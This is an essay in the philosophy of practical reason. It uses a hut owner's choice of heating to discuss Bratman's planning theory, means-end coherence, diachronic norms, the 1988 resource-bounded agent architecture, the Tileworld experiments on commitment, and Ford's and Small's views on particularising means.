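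A defender of expected value could answer that the agent has not finished working out her preferences, and sometimes that will be right. But the theory assumes that her preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options she either prefers one or is indifferent. Wallace and Kiesewetter warn that assumptions like this may be more questionable than they look. If her preferences do have gaps, calculation won't fill them, and she will still have to choose how to heat the hut.

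### What settling adds

The planning theory in Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans, which settle questions that wanting and evaluating leave open. The owner can want both the stove and the insulation without being irrational, even though she knows she can't have both. She can also judge that the stove is better without having decided to buy it, just as people judge that they should go to bed and stay up anyway. Once she intends to buy the stove, she has settled how to heat the hut, unless something leads her to reopen the question.

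Bratman (2017), in *Rational Planning Agency*, adds that plans pose problems of means, filter solutions to those problems and guide action. For example, an owner who has settled on the stove has to find someone to fit it. She has £250 left, so she can rule out a £300 desk without considering its merits. She also stays home on the day the supplier sets for delivery.

An owner who doesn't settle on a means can lose an option she had good reason to choose. On 1 November she leans towards insulation and spends £500 on it. A week later she leans towards the stove, which costs £450, but she has only £200 left. She can still buy the heater, but she can't afford the stove, even if she now thinks it was the better choice.

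Being able to cancel orders only slows this down. Suppose each supplier keeps £100 of a cancelled order. After two changes of mind she has £500, which would buy the stove but not the insulation and heater. After a third she has £400 and can afford neither. It is especially easy to keep switching between options she can't rank, because each time she can truthfully say that the new course is no worse than the old one, even counting the £100 she loses.

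If she does nothing by 17 November, a new stove can't be ready by 1 December, and she will have given up that option without deciding against it.

### The requirement of means-end coherence

If the owner intends a warm hut, knows that she has to choose a means now, and chooses none, she seems to be making a mistake, however good her end is. Philosophers usually describe the mistake in terms of necessary means. Brunero, in *Cognitivism about Practical Rationality*, works with this version:

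Rationality requires that, if one intends E and believes that one will do E only if one intends M, then one intends M.

The belief has to be about *intending* M, not just about M. Broome's conference-goer need not intend a registration that her secretary will handle. In a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy example, a dentist need not intend the pain she expects to cause by removing a tooth, but she must intend to use her instruments. The intention must also be necessary now. A new doctoral student who intends to get her degree need not already intend to hand in the final form.

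This version does not quite describe what is wrong with an owner who can't choose between the stove and the insulation. Neither is necessary, so she could intend to get one or the other and then go back and forth until it is too late for both. Bratman's broader version covers her case directly. It requires someone who intends an end to settle on some sufficient means to it, no matter which, once she believes that she needs to settle now.

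Sergio Tenenbaum claims that anyone pursuing an end must pursue *at least one* sufficient means to it, and is irrational if she knowingly pursues none. A requirement to intend *every* sufficient means would clearly be wrong. In *The Extended Theory of Instrumental Rationality and Means-Ends Coherence*, Brunero imagines someone who intends to give money to a charity and knows that she could send a cheque or put cash in a box. She needs to intend only one of these.

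Brunero offers a counterexample to this as well. Patty, who has just become head of a philosophy department, wants the dean's permission to hire a logician. She knows that blackmailing the dean would work, but she refuses to do it. Instead, she lobbies his advisers and writes a detailed request, without being sure that this will be enough. She passes up the only means she knows to be sufficient, and this is not irrational.

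Tenenbaum's theory allows him to say that Patty's end is now only to *try* to get a hire, and lobbying is enough for that. Brunero responds by changing the case. Patty could now get the hire just by collecting some papers from the mathematics building, but she has a phobia of the building, so she lobbies the dean's advisers instead. If the first Patty is rational because she is only trying, this one should be too, but she seems irrational. The difference is that the first Patty has a good reason to refuse the sure means, and a theory based only on how means relate to ends can't take account of that reason.

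Bratman's broader version has a similar problem. The hut's owner has two courses open to her, with chances of success of 0.9 and 0.8. Neither is certain to work, so strictly speaking she knows of no sufficient means and can only settle on means that give her an acceptable chance. Whether a chance is acceptable depends on her other options and on how bad failure would be, so she can't apply Bratman's requirement without some evaluation.

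### Creating reasons from nothing

Intending to have a warm hut does not by itself give an owner a reason to buy a source of heat. White shows why in *Intention and Prediction in Means-End Reasoning*. He imagines deciding to rotate the square tiles in his bathroom by 90 degrees, which would leave the floor looking and working exactly as before. He would have to tear the tiles up, turn them and stick them down again. If his decision gave him a reason to take each of these steps, it would give him a reason to carry out the whole pointless project, because the project consists of those steps. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, because he would be creating reasons just by forming an intention.

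One could reply that the decision does create a reason, but one too weak to notice beside the obvious reasons not to tear up a floor. White therefore adds a more general argument. Whether an end is worth adopting depends partly on the drawbacks of its means. If adopting the end strengthened the reasons for taking the means, it would also strengthen the case for the end itself. Someone deliberating would then need to know which end they were going to choose before they could work out which one to choose.

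The danger of bootstrapping affects how philosophers state the requirement. They distinguish two versions by what "rationality requires" applies to:

- **Narrow scope:** If you intend E and believe that you will do E only if you intend M, then rationality requires you to intend M.
- **Wide scope:** Rationality requires that, if you intend E and believe that you will do E only if you intend M, then you intend M.

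The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the narrow-scope and wide-scope versions of the means-end requirement to a ruler who intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. On the narrow-scope version, rationality requires him to intend the killing. If he ought to do whatever rationality requires, he ought to intend it, which is absurd. On the wide-scope version, which Broome defends, rationality rules out only having this intention and belief without intending the killing. The ruler can therefore also comply by giving up his intention to stay in power or by ceasing to believe that he has to kill anyone.

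Giving up the end is therefore a legitimate way to become coherent. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Rhyss, 2025) introduces a paper by Rhyss, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, which argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. They are responding to an argument about superintelligent AI, but the same point would apply to the ruler, who makes no mistake in means-end reasoning if he loses interest in power.

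Critics object that the wide-scope version treats all three ways out as equally good, even though the ruler would be deceiving himself if he talked himself out of his belief just to become coherent. This objection is not very strong, because the requirement implies only that each change would remove the incoherence. The ruler also has to respect his evidence, which can rule out dropping the belief.

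The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* describes a more serious difficulty. If the ruler is psychologically unable to change his ambition or his belief, he can become coherent only by intending the killing. If he ought to be coherent, and ought to take any necessary means to what he ought to do, then he ought to intend the killing. One can avoid this conclusion by holding that his incoherence is irrational without holding that he *ought* to be coherent, but then it is unclear why anyone should care about coherence.

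### Deriving the requirement from belief

Some philosophers, including Gilbert Harman and David Velleman, think the rules for belief can explain the requirement. This view is called cognitivism about practical rationality. Its usual starting point is that someone who intends to do something believes that she will do it. If the owner intends to warm the hut but doesn't intend to get any source of heat, she then has two beliefs:

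1. I will warm the hut.
2. I will warm the hut only if I intend to get a source of heat.

The rules for belief require her to conclude that she intends to get a source of heat, or to give up one of these beliefs. If she gives up the first, she no longer intends to warm the hut, because that intention would involve the belief. If she gives up the second, she no longer thinks that she needs the intention she lacks. Either change would make her coherent. Drawing the conclusion would make her coherent only if the conclusion were true, and people can be wrong about what they intend. Cognitivists therefore have to explain why a false belief about one's own intentions would be irrational here.

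Brunero argues that the starting point is mistaken. A man who intends to lift a heavy log off his porch may have no idea whether he will manage it. Bratman's example is a cyclist who intends to stop at a bookshop on the way home but does not believe that he will, because he knows he tends to go on "autopilot" once he is riding. The hut owner could be in the same position if she gives her plan only a 0.8 chance of success.

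Harman responds that such people intend only to *try*. But suppose the man thinks he will lift the log only if he bends his knees, and has no intention of bending them. He is plainly incoherent. Yet bending his knees isn't necessary for *trying*, since last time he tried with straight legs and failed. If he intends only to try, he hasn't left out any necessary means, and cognitivists can't explain why he is incoherent.

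Cognitivists can retreat to a weaker claim, that someone who intends to do something does not believe that she *won't* do it. Suppose the owner knows that she doesn't intend to get any source of heat, and that she won't warm the hut without this intention. It follows that she won't warm it. If she draws this conclusion, she can no longer intend to warm it, so the weaker claim connects her incoherence with a problem in her beliefs.

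However, it gives the wrong account of how she can solve the problem. She has excellent evidence that she doesn't intend to get a source of heat. If she were only trying to form accurate beliefs, she should accept that the hut will stay cold and give up her end. But it would be just as rational for her to decide to order a stove. Brunero concludes that even if everyone who is incoherent in this way also has incoherent beliefs, the rules for belief do not explain the practical requirement. This seems right, because the owner can change her intentions and doesn't have to treat them only as evidence about her future.

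### Kolodny's doubt

Niko Kolodny doubts that rationality requires coherence as such. He asks what reason anyone could have to be coherent for its own sake, and has compared concern for such coherence to concern for "psychic tidiness". Raz had already called instrumental rationality a myth, and *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* treats Raz's objections as special cases of the wider doubts about coherence that Kolodny explored.

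He also explains why incoherence seems so bad. Suppose the owner intends to warm the hut and believes that she will do so only if she intends to get a source of heat, but does not intend to get one. Perhaps she shouldn't intend to warm the hut. If she should, perhaps her belief is unjustified. If it is justified, she ought to intend to get a source of heat. In each case she has gone wrong by ordinary standards, so we don't need a separate standard of coherence. *Intentions, Akrasia, and Mere Permissibility* points out that this kind of view has to show both that incoherent people always go wrong in one of these more specific ways and that this is what makes their incoherence bad.

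Ends that are permissible but not obligatory make the first of these hard to show. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023), you may go to the supermarket but don't have to, and your evidence shows that you can get there only by getting on your bike. Nothing is wrong with intending to go, believing that you need to get on your bike, or deciding not to get on it, but it is irrational to have all three attitudes together. The hut example is similar, since nobody has to spend the winter in a hut.

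Kiesewetter replies that people who keep intentions they won't carry out are liable to waste resources. An owner who keeps reading stove catalogues for a plan she won't carry out, for example, is wasting her evenings. But this reply is less convincing when the intention wastes almost nothing, because the person is still incoherent.

Kolodny's own reply is that adopting an end can change what you have reason to do, because it makes you more likely to follow through. White's example makes this attractive. He could spend the afternoon with a friend who lives north of the river, or he could go south to see a Van Gogh exhibition. Both are worthwhile, but if he is going to the exhibition, crossing the river would be a waste of time. Similarly, the owner has no reason to have the chimney swept if she is going to insulate the hut. On Kolodny's view, the strength of her reason to take a step depends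 on how likely the step is to help bring about something worthwhile, and that likelihood depends partly on what she intends.

White thinks this allows a milder kind of bootstrapping. Suppose heating the hut with a stove would be much better than insulating it, but the owner stubbornly intends to insulate. Sweeping the chimney will now probably achieve nothing, while measuring the walls will probably help to warm the hut. So she would have more reason to measure the walls, just because she made the worse choice. White proposes instead that she has a reason to sweep the chimney *for the sake of* heating the hut with a stove, but never a reason simply to sweep it. This explains why sweeping it would be pointless if she is going to insulate, without implying that her choice has made insulation any better.

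### Bratman's defence

Bratman tries to justify coherence by pointing out that people who plan can organise their lives and cooperate with others much better than people who don't. But he accepts that this is not a full defence, because a generally useful habit need not be useful on every occasion. He therefore adds that coherence is part of governing oneself. An owner who intends to warm the hut but won't settle on a means when she needs to fails to direct her own conduct. If she has a reason to govern herself, she has a reason to avoid this failure.

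Bratman's view also addresses ends that people can't change. In Kieran Setiya's example, a man can't give up his intention to smoke or his belief that he has to buy cigarettes to do so. If he had a reason to be coherent, he would seem to have a reason to buy cigarettes. Bratman replies that a man who can't change his end can't govern himself in this matter, so he has no such reason.

Lee (2025), in *Brunero’s Non-Normative Disjunctivism and Means-Ends Reasoning*, describes a counterexample of Brunero's in which someone wants a man to smoke and would block any decision to stop. The man never decides to stop, so nobody interferes with him. He can't change his end, yet he seems to be governing himself. If he is, Bratman's argument would still give him a reason to buy cigarettes.

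Brunero thinks that incoherence is irrational but that we need not have a reason to avoid it. On his view, the function of a belief is to be true and the function of an intention is to control action. If the owner intends to warm the hut without intending the means she thinks necessary, then either her belief about the means is false or she won't do what she intends, so at least one of these attitudes fails in its function.

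He supports this with the case of Henri, a professor who intends to get a new course certified and knows that he must contact some administrators to do so, but does not intend to contact them. The head of his department can tell what he intends. She likes him for planning to certify the course, and his failure to plan to contact the administrators may spare him future administrative work. Henri benefits from being incoherent, so it is hard to see why he *ought* to change.

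Lee replies that Henri has still broken a valid rule of reasoning. Others can justifiably criticise him for this, and Lee thinks being open to such criticism gives Henri a reason not to be incoherent. Brunero agrees that Henri is irrational, so the dispute is about whether being open to criticism gives him a reason to change. Lee assumes that it does, which is very close to what Brunero denies.

Bratman's defence works better for the hut owner than for Henri or the smoker, because she can still change her end and gains nothing by failing to choose. But even if she has a reason to be coherent, she could satisfy it by giving up the hut. To decide whether to order the stove instead, she has to ask whether a warm hut is worth £450 to her.

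## Filling in a partial plan over time

On 1 November the hut owner can commit herself to having the hut at 16 °C by 1 December and leave open how to heat it, who will fit the equipment and where to buy fuel. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, describe two ways a plan can be partial. It can leave stretches of time empty, as when someone has a morning lecture, an afternoon meeting and nothing decided for the hour after the meeting. It can also fix an end and leave the means open, as when someone has decided to pick up a book but hasn't decided which route to take or which card to pay with.

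People start with partial plans because they have limited time and knowledge. Thinking takes time, and the world may change while they think. A detailed plan for the distant future also depends on guesses, so much of the detail goes to waste. The owner could choose her coal merchant today, but she would not need one if she never bought a stove.

She could go to the other extreme and decide nothing until she has to act. Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, gives two reasons against this. People often have little time to deliberate when they have to act, so deciding earlier lets them give their actions more thought. They also need to coordinate with others and with their own later activities. If the owner's brother is going to help, he needs to know which weekend to keep free.

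### How a partial plan guides later thinking

One of Bratman's trips shows how a partial plan can both create a problem of means and rule out a solution. He intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening, so he has to decide how to get from his hotel to the airport. An afternoon limousine would get him there, but he also plans to meet an old friend that afternoon. That leaves a taxi or a bus after the meeting, and he weighs speed and convenience against cost only for those two.

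A partial plan rules out less than a complete one. In an example from Bratman and colleagues, someone who plans to spend all her cash at lunch can still plan to buy a book, because she might pay by card. If she had already decided to pay for the book in cash, the two plans would conflict.

This flexibility has a drawback. Suppose the owner sees a desk for £200 while she still has £700 and hasn't chosen how to heat the hut. The desk is compatible with her partial plan, since she could buy it and the £450 stove for £650. But the desk, the insulation and the heater would cost £760, more than she has. If she buys the desk, she rules out insulation without having thought about it. She therefore needs to check which ways of completing the plan she would lose, as well as whether any would remain.

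### When a decision falls due

The owner must start by 17 November if she wants the stove, and by 22 November if she wants the insulation and heater. The table also shows the expected values from the earlier comparison, in which a habitable hut was worth £2,000 to her.

| When she starts | Courses still open | Expected value of the better one |
|---|---|---|
| By 17 November | Stove, or insulation and heater | £1,350 |
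| 18 to 22 November | Insulation and heater | £1,040 |
| After 22 November | Neither | Nothing, since she misses her end |

Bratman and colleagues say that means-end reasoning may happen at any time until the plan is in danger of becoming incoherent, and must happen then. The owner's plan to heat the hut somehow reaches that point on 22 November. Until then she can truly say that she still has time to choose a means, so she could miss the chance to choose the stove without her plan becoming incoherent. If she thinks the stove is the better course, that is why she has to decide by the 17th, five days before coherence requires a decision.

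Waiting can still be worthwhile if she expects to learn something. Suppose the stove's only risk is a cracked flue, and a sweep can inspect it on 12 November. There is a 0.9 chance that the flue is sound, in which case the stove is certain to work and is worth £2,000 − £450 = £1,550. There is a 0.1 chance that it is cracked, and she will then choose insulation, worth £1,040. The expected value of waiting is

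0.9 × £1,550 + 0.1 × £1,040 = £1,499,

which is £149 more than she would get by ordering the stove now. She should wait, provided the sweep charges less than that. If the sweep can't come until the 18th, the inspection is useless to her, because by then it will be too late to order a stove whatever the sweep finds.

Deciding early leaves time to recover if something goes wrong. Suppose a supplier takes a week to discover that the stove is out of stock, and then refunds her. If she ordered on 10 November, she finds out on the 17th and has five days left to switch to insulation. If she ordered on the 17th, she finds out on the 24th, when it is too late for either option. Deciding early also spares her from comparing stoves every evening. So she should generally wait for news that could change her choice, but leave enough time to recover from a failure. She can decide different steps at different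 times, and can leave the choice of coal merchant until the stove is on its way.

### The 1988 architecture

Bratman and colleagues turned this picture into a design for an artificial agent. The agent stores its beliefs, its desires and the plans it has adopted. It also has a library of recipes, which record what actions achieve under what conditions, much as STRIPS operators do. Four processes use this information:

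1. The means-end reasoner takes each partial plan and proposes ways to fill it in.
2. The opportunity analyser proposes options when the surroundings change, even if they serve no end the agent has adopted.
3. The filtering process compares each option with the agent's plans. A compatibility filter blocks options that conflict with them, but an override can call for a closer look at a blocked option.
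4. Deliberation weighs the remaining options and produces an intention, which becomes part of the agent's plans.

Suppose the owner chooses the stove on 5 November but hasn't paid for it yet. She then sees a similar stove for £440. Buying it would conflict with her plan to buy the first one, so the compatibility filter blocks it, and a saving of £10 is too small to trigger the override. Next, a neighbour offers her some leftover insulation for £100. With a £60 heater, this would warm the hut for £160, £290 less than the first stove. If any saving above £100 triggers her override, she reopens the question and compares the two options. She may still decide to stick with the stove.

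The filter has to take much less computation than deliberation, or it would save nothing. One suggestion in the paper is to check only whether activities overlap in time and place, which a computer can do quickly. A rough filter may be "leaky", letting through options that conflict with the plan, or "clogged", blocking options that do not.

The paper uses Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment, to explore how sensitive the override should be. She sets off to fix a faulty display and takes a replacement picture tube, assuming that the old one has burnt out. In the paper's terms, she is cautious when an option that conflicts with her plan leads her to reconsider it, and bold when it doesn't.

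| What Rosie finds | What she does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Someone turned the contrast down | Reconsiders and turns it up | Caution pays, because this is far cheaper |
| The old tube is repairable, and repair is slightly better | Reconsiders and repairs it | Caution doesn't pay, because thinking costs more than she gains |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Reconsiders and replaces it anyway | Caution doesn't pay |
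| A spare tube, worse than hers | Uses her own | Boldness pays |
| A spare tube, slightly better and easy to compare | Uses her own | Boldness doesn't pay |
| A spare tube, slightly better, but comparing them would disrupt other important work | Uses her own | Boldness pays |

In the last case, Rosie uses the worse tube even though she would have switched if she had thought about it. "Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning" doesn't count this as a fault, because the better tube wasn't worth the effort of thinking about it.

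They also argue that no override could get every case right. A perfect override would make Rosie deliberate only when deliberating would lead to a worthwhile change, but then she could switch whenever it went off, without deliberating. A designer can only adjust how often each kind of mistake occurs. If tubes are very expensive, Rosie should probably reconsider whenever she finds an alternative to replacing one. If the available tubes are nearly identical, she should use the one she brought.

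*A counterfactual account of diachronic structural rationality* (Altner 2021) proposes a different test. Roughly, people should reconsider when new information would have changed their overall assessment when they first deliberated. This gives a different answer in the second row of the table. If Rosie had known that repair was slightly better, she would have planned a repair, so on Altner's test she should reconsider. Altner deliberately sets aside the time and effort that thinking takes, which are the whole reason for the 1988 filter. The test seems better for identifying whether an earlier decision still has its original support, and the filter is better for an agent with other things to do.

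The paper specifies an architecture but leaves some hard parts unbuilt, including a way to detect threats to means-end coherence. An agent with this architecture would fill in its plan in time only if something alerted it that 17 or 22 November was approaching.

### Planners that postpone order and objects

Planning programs had been leaving choices open since the 1970s, though for a different reason. A least-commitment planner doesn't order two steps, or choose a particular object for a step, until something in the plan forces it to. Earl Sacerdoti's NOAH is the classic example of a planner that leaves the order open.

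The Sussman anomaly, where C starts on top of A and the goal is A on B and B on C, shows why it helps to delay ordering the steps. The planner starts with its three steps ordered as little as possible and looks for steps that would interfere with others. A block can't move while another is on top of it, so C must move to the table before B goes on C, and B must go on C before A goes on B. These two constraints fix the whole order, and the planner never has to undo a tower it has built.

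A partial plan can leave the choice of objects open in the same way. The owner's plan can include "a heater of no more than 2 kW" without naming a model, until another condition, such as price, narrows the choice.

Bratman and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance to NOAH but point out that programs like it used partial plans only as a stage in producing a finished plan, whereas their own agent *acts* on them. A least-commitment planner postpones choices to avoid backtracking, and usually starts with all the information it will ever get. The owner postpones hers partly because the sweep hasn't come yet. She can order insulation today and choose the heater next week, after seeing what the shops have. This is riskier than finishing the plan first, because she may find no suitable heater, but it lets her use information she couldn't have got by planning on 1 November.

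### Experiments on how often to reconsider

*Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a simulated world for testing agents that have to reason while their surroundings change. An agent moves around a grid, delivering tiles to holes and avoiding obstacles, while objects appear and disappear. Researchers can vary how fast the world changes and how readily the agent reconsiders its plans.

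Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified version of Tileworld to compare agents ranging from cautious, which reconsider at every opportunity, to bold, which don't reconsider until they have carried out their current plan. Pollack, in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, reports that their experiments showed filtering to be useful. But the agents had very little to deliberate about. In the original Tileworld, the only kind of goal was to fill a hole, and the score for a hole didn't depend on how the agent filled it.

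Pollack therefore repeated the work in a richer setting. Agents had to refuel, could build stockpiles, and earned more for filling a hole with tiles of the matching shape. She tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of each combination, for a total of 7,854. Each trial lasted 80,000 ticks, where a tick is the time the agent takes to move one unit of distance.

More committed agents tended to do better. The table shows part of her comparison of the most and least committed agents. The *t* statistic measures the gap between their average scores relative to how much the scores varied.

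| Rate of change | *t* | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (slowest) | 1.1 | No |
| 5 | 3.1 | Yes |
| 20 | 7.0 | Yes |
| 40 | 3.2 | Yes |
| 60 (fastest) | 0.7 | No |

Pollack explains the rise and fall by two factors: the time deliberation takes and the good options an agent misses by ignoring new ones. In a slow world, few new options turn up and the agent has plenty of time to consider them, so ignoring them saves little. As the world speeds up, deliberation uses up time the agent needs. But at very high speeds the agent completes a smaller share of its possible tasks, so ignoring a good one matters more. At the fastest rate, both agents scored very poorly. Stronger commitment also stopped helping beyond a certain point.

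These results support the central claim of the 1988 paper, that sticking to plans can be worthwhile overall even though it sometimes leads to worse choices. They don't show how strongly a person should commit. The differences were "not enormous", in Pollack's words, and *t* measures how reliable a difference is, not how large. Tileworld is deliberately artificial, and where commitment helps most will depend on how long an agent takes to think and how much it loses by missing a chance. The experiments varied only how readily agents reconsidered, so they don't show that planning in stages is better than planning everything at the start.

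### Is there a norm to fill in one's plans?

Suppose the owner never thinks about how to heat the hut. Each day until the 22nd she intends a warm hut and correctly believes that she can choose a means later. On the evening of the 22nd she shrugs and gives up the goal. She never intended the end while refusing to choose a means at a time when she had to. Yet something seems to have gone wrong over those three weeks.

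Philosophers call a norm synchronic if it concerns a person's attitudes at one time, and diachronic if it concerns how those attitudes develop over time. Bratman (2016), *The Rational Dynamics of Planning Agency*, treats consistency and means-end coherence as synchronic norms, and the stability of plans as governed by a diachronic one. *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* counts a requirement as irreducibly diachronic if someone can break it without breaking any synchronic requirement. The owner who shrugs seems to do this.

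Brian Hedden denies that there are any such requirements. Lenman quotes his thesis in *Reasons without Humans*: "All requirements of rationality are synchronic." Hedden also holds, in *Time-slice rationality*, that a person's relation to herself at another time is not importantly different, for judging rationality, from her relation to somebody else. On this view, the owner's plan of 1 November has no special authority over her on the 10th, though she may learn something from it about what is worth doing.

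In *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans*, Snedegar (2017) replies that a theory of rationality needs at least one diachronic norm for reasoning, one that requires agents to fill in the details of their partial plans. He also considers how a synchronic theory might handle such plans.

One synchronic answer is that the owner made her mistake on particular days. On the 17th she still believed that the stove was her best option and that this was her last chance to order it, so letting the day pass went against her own beliefs and preferences. If she knew she was forgetful, on the 1st she should also have intended to look into heating by the 10th. This answer covers most realistic cases. It is less convincing if she never thought about stoves or insulation and so had no view about them. Then no belief or preference of hers counts against letting the 17th pass, and a norm to get on with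 planning seems to explain the fault better.

Synchronic norms also face the problem that reasoning takes time. In *Rational Delay*, Podgorski (2017) points out that there is always a gap between gaining a reason and fully responding to it. If the owner learns at noon that she must choose now, she counts as irrational under a strict synchronic norm one second later, even though she is already comparing prices. But Podgorski argues that the most natural diachronic norms have the same problem. In *A Reply to the Synchronist*, he defends norms on processes, which would assess how she is reasoning rather than which attitudes she has at each moment.

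Broome (2015), in *Synchronic requirements and diachronic permissions*, takes a middle position. His rule for instrumental reasoning is a permission, and he holds that diachronic permissions regulate all the reasoning by which people come to satisfy synchronic requirements. This fits people's freedom to choose when to plan, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with never planning.

A defender of synchronic norms could accept norms on reasoning, but only as rules for becoming coherent in time. Both sides would then give much the same practical advice. They would still disagree about the owner who shrugs, because she became coherent by dropping her end. If the hut was worth having, she lost something through neglect, and that neglect is hard to describe by looking at one moment.

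### The objection that people mostly improvise

Some researchers think this picture gives plans too large a role. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman argued that plans are a resource people use when they act, but do not determine what they do. In her best-known example, a canoeist may plan a descent through rapids carefully from the bank, but once in the water will rely on skill and respond to the current.

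Philip Agre and David Chapman supported a similar view with Pengi, a program that played a video game about a penguin chased by bees through a maze of ice blocks. Pengi chose each move without building a plan, by attending to whatever mattered at that moment, such as the nearest bee or a block it could kick. Its success suggested that activity can look organised without following a plan. According to *Hierarchy and sequence vs full parallelism in action selection*, proofs that general planning is intractable, including one of Chapman's, also encouraged the change of approach.

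This is a serious objection to agents that work out every step and then execute the list blindly. It is weaker against partial plans, which leave the details open so the agent can respond to what it finds. Suchman's canoeist improvises in the water, but that improvisation depends on having already chosen a river, brought a canoe and picked a line through the rapids that will make the skilled part easier.

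Pengi also had what it needed in front of it, whereas nothing the hut owner can see on 17 November marks it as the last day to order a stove. If she waits for frost on the window, she may well be too late, however skilfully she responds. But she can't plan in advance how to angle a stovepipe past a joist she didn't know was there. In *Information Gathering as a Planning Task*, Pryor and Collins say that reactive planners respond quickly but don't project the results of a sequence of actions, while classical planners project in detail but make unrealistic assumptions about a changing world. They conclude that an agent should ideally be able both to respond quickly and to project ahead.

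We can't tell from that reply, or from a video game and a canoe trip, how much of ordinary life people improvise. The amount probably varies with the activity. Plans matter most when an early step, such as ordering the stove, takes effect much later.

### Recognising when planning has gone wrong

Someone over-plans when she settles details that could have waited without harm and that later information is likely to change. For example, the owner over-plans if she schedules coal deliveries for the whole winter before the sweep has looked at the flue. A planner who discards much of her plan before using it has probably over-planned. In *GROVE*, a thesis on how artificial agents should revise their intentions, Leask similarly says that planning in stages avoids work on circumstances that may never occur.

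Drift is harder to see, because drifting can look just like sensible waiting. Not every pause is drift. *Rational powers in action III* calls baking a cake a "gappy" action, since the baker may stop to listen to the radio between whipping the eggs and measuring the flour. To tell whether the owner is drifting on 12 November, we can ask what she is waiting for and when she will decide. "The sweep comes this afternoon, and I'll order tonight" is a good answer. If she has no answer, and on the 18th insulation has become her only option without her choosing it, she has drifted. Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, notes that Bratman's account deliberately leaves out intentions that people abandon without reconsidering them. Drift often ends this way, when the owner stops thinking about the hut.

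Constant reconsideration is easier to see in an agent's record. If the owner has reopened the choice of stove five times since the 5th, learned nothing new and chosen the stove each time, she is wasting her evenings. Reopening it once because of the neighbour's cheap insulation is not a waste, even if she still chooses the stove. Bratman and colleagues suggest that an agent might learn from such a record, becoming harder to interrupt after too much fruitless deliberation and easier to interrupt after too many missed opportunities. One pointless reconsideration proves little, since even a well-designed Rosie will sometimes stop to compare two tubes and then fit the one she brought.

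## Identifying a means that is available here and now

Suppose the hut owner waits until 17 November, the last day she can start on the stove, and then goes to the shop with her money. There are two unmarked crates of the same size in the back room. One contains the 5 kW stove, and the other a 3 kW stove, which would keep the hut at only about 12 °C. The shop assistant doesn't know which is which.

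Her plan is sound, since a 5 kW stove would heat the hut, she can afford one, and this shop has one. But she can't tell from "buy the 5 kW stove" which of the two crates to take. She has an even chance of being right if she guesses, but if she opens either crate, she will know what is in both.

A more detailed description of the stove wouldn't help her. She could add the maker's name and the colour of the enamel and still not know which crate to point to, because those details are hidden inside the crates too. She has to connect the description with one of the two objects in front of her, a step called particularisation.

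### Specific and particular

Anscombe calls an end particular if it concerns a given individual, such as the very stove someone found in a shop rather than any stove of that type. A particular end can still be vague, like making this hut habitable. Small points out that an end can also be specific without being particular, as when someone sets out to write a paper on the practicality of practical inference.

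He adds that particularisation, unlike specification, is all or nothing. That seems right about whether the owner knows which crate to take, but her odds of guessing correctly can improve by degrees. If she could rule out eight of ten crates, her odds would rise from one in ten to one in two, though she still wouldn't know which crate to take.

Small therefore thinks that practical reasoning needs premises of two forms:

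| Premise | What it does | The owner's version |
|---|---|---|
| Doing A is a way of doing B | Specifies | Buying the 5 kW stove is a way of heating the hut |
| Doing A to *this* is doing A | Particularises | Buying *this* is buying the 5 kW stove |

People can reach these premises in either order. A man who wants to kill his father's killer has to work out how to do it, who the killer is and which sword to use. He may well start with the method. An assassin may instead wait until the target is in view before choosing a method. Similarly, the owner might notice an old stove in a neighbour's shed and only then ask whether it would heat her hut.

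### Ford's argument about the minor premise

Many philosophers take the minor premise of a practical syllogism to be a belief about means and ends. Ford (2016), in *On What Is in Front of Your Nose*, quotes Michael Smith, who describes such beliefs as being about "the ways in which one thing leads to another". Ford thinks this leaves out what mattered to Aristotle, for whom the minor premise concerns particular things and depends on perception. He argues that unless we include the agent's perception of the people and things in front of them, we can't explain how practical reasoning reaches a conclusion.

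Small quotes Ford's example of someone trying to disarm a bomb. He knows that snipping the wire that connects the detonator to the explosive would disarm it, but he can't tell which wire that is. Until he can, this knowledge is "useless information", and he is aware that it is useless. It doesn't recommend any action to him, or even seem to.

More beliefs of the same kind would not enable the owner to act, however many she added. She may believe that she can buy the 5 kW stove by pointing to the crate that contains it, and that she can point to that crate by walking up to it and raising her arm. Both beliefs are true, but they repeat the description she started with, so she still doesn't know which way to walk.

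In Ford's other example, someone who wants to know the time decides to look at his watch. He first has to identify some material object as his watch, and the only way to do that is to look for it. He just turns his wrist if he is wearing it, but he may have to search for some time if it is in a drawer. Either way, he performs an intentional action before he has the premise from which he will act.

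This makes it harder to say where reasoning ends and action begins. Small suggests that the answer depends on how broadly we use the word "deliberation". In a narrow sense, deliberation only selects and combines what the agent already knows about means, so prising open a crate isn't part of it. In a broader sense, it includes whatever she does thoughtfully to find out how to reach her end. The narrow sense is closer to ordinary usage, but it implies that she can't complete her deliberation without first doing something that isn't deliberation.

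### Would a belief about "this" be enough?

A defender of the usual view could reply that the owner needs only one more belief. When she opens the left-hand crate and sees the larger stove, she comes to believe that this crate contains the 5 kW stove, and she buys it. In *Praktische Wahrnehmung*, Ford allows that beliefs can concern particular things, but he points out that they can also concern laws of nature, probabilities or rules of logic. So just calling the minor premise a belief doesn't explain why it has to be about something the agent can pick out.

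The extra belief also isn't a means-end belief in Smith's sense. Lighting the stove leads to a warm hut, but buying this crate and buying the 5 kW stove are the same purchase, so one doesn't lead to the other.

We can test the reply further by adding a delay. Suppose the owner opened the left-hand crate on the 16th, saw the 5 kW stove, nailed the lid back down and went home. Overnight, the assistant moved both crates. On the 17th she still believes, correctly, that the crate she opened contains the right stove, but she again has to guess which crate that is. If she had put a chalk mark on it, she could recognise it and take it. So she must be able to pick out the crate when she acts, as well as having a true belief about it.

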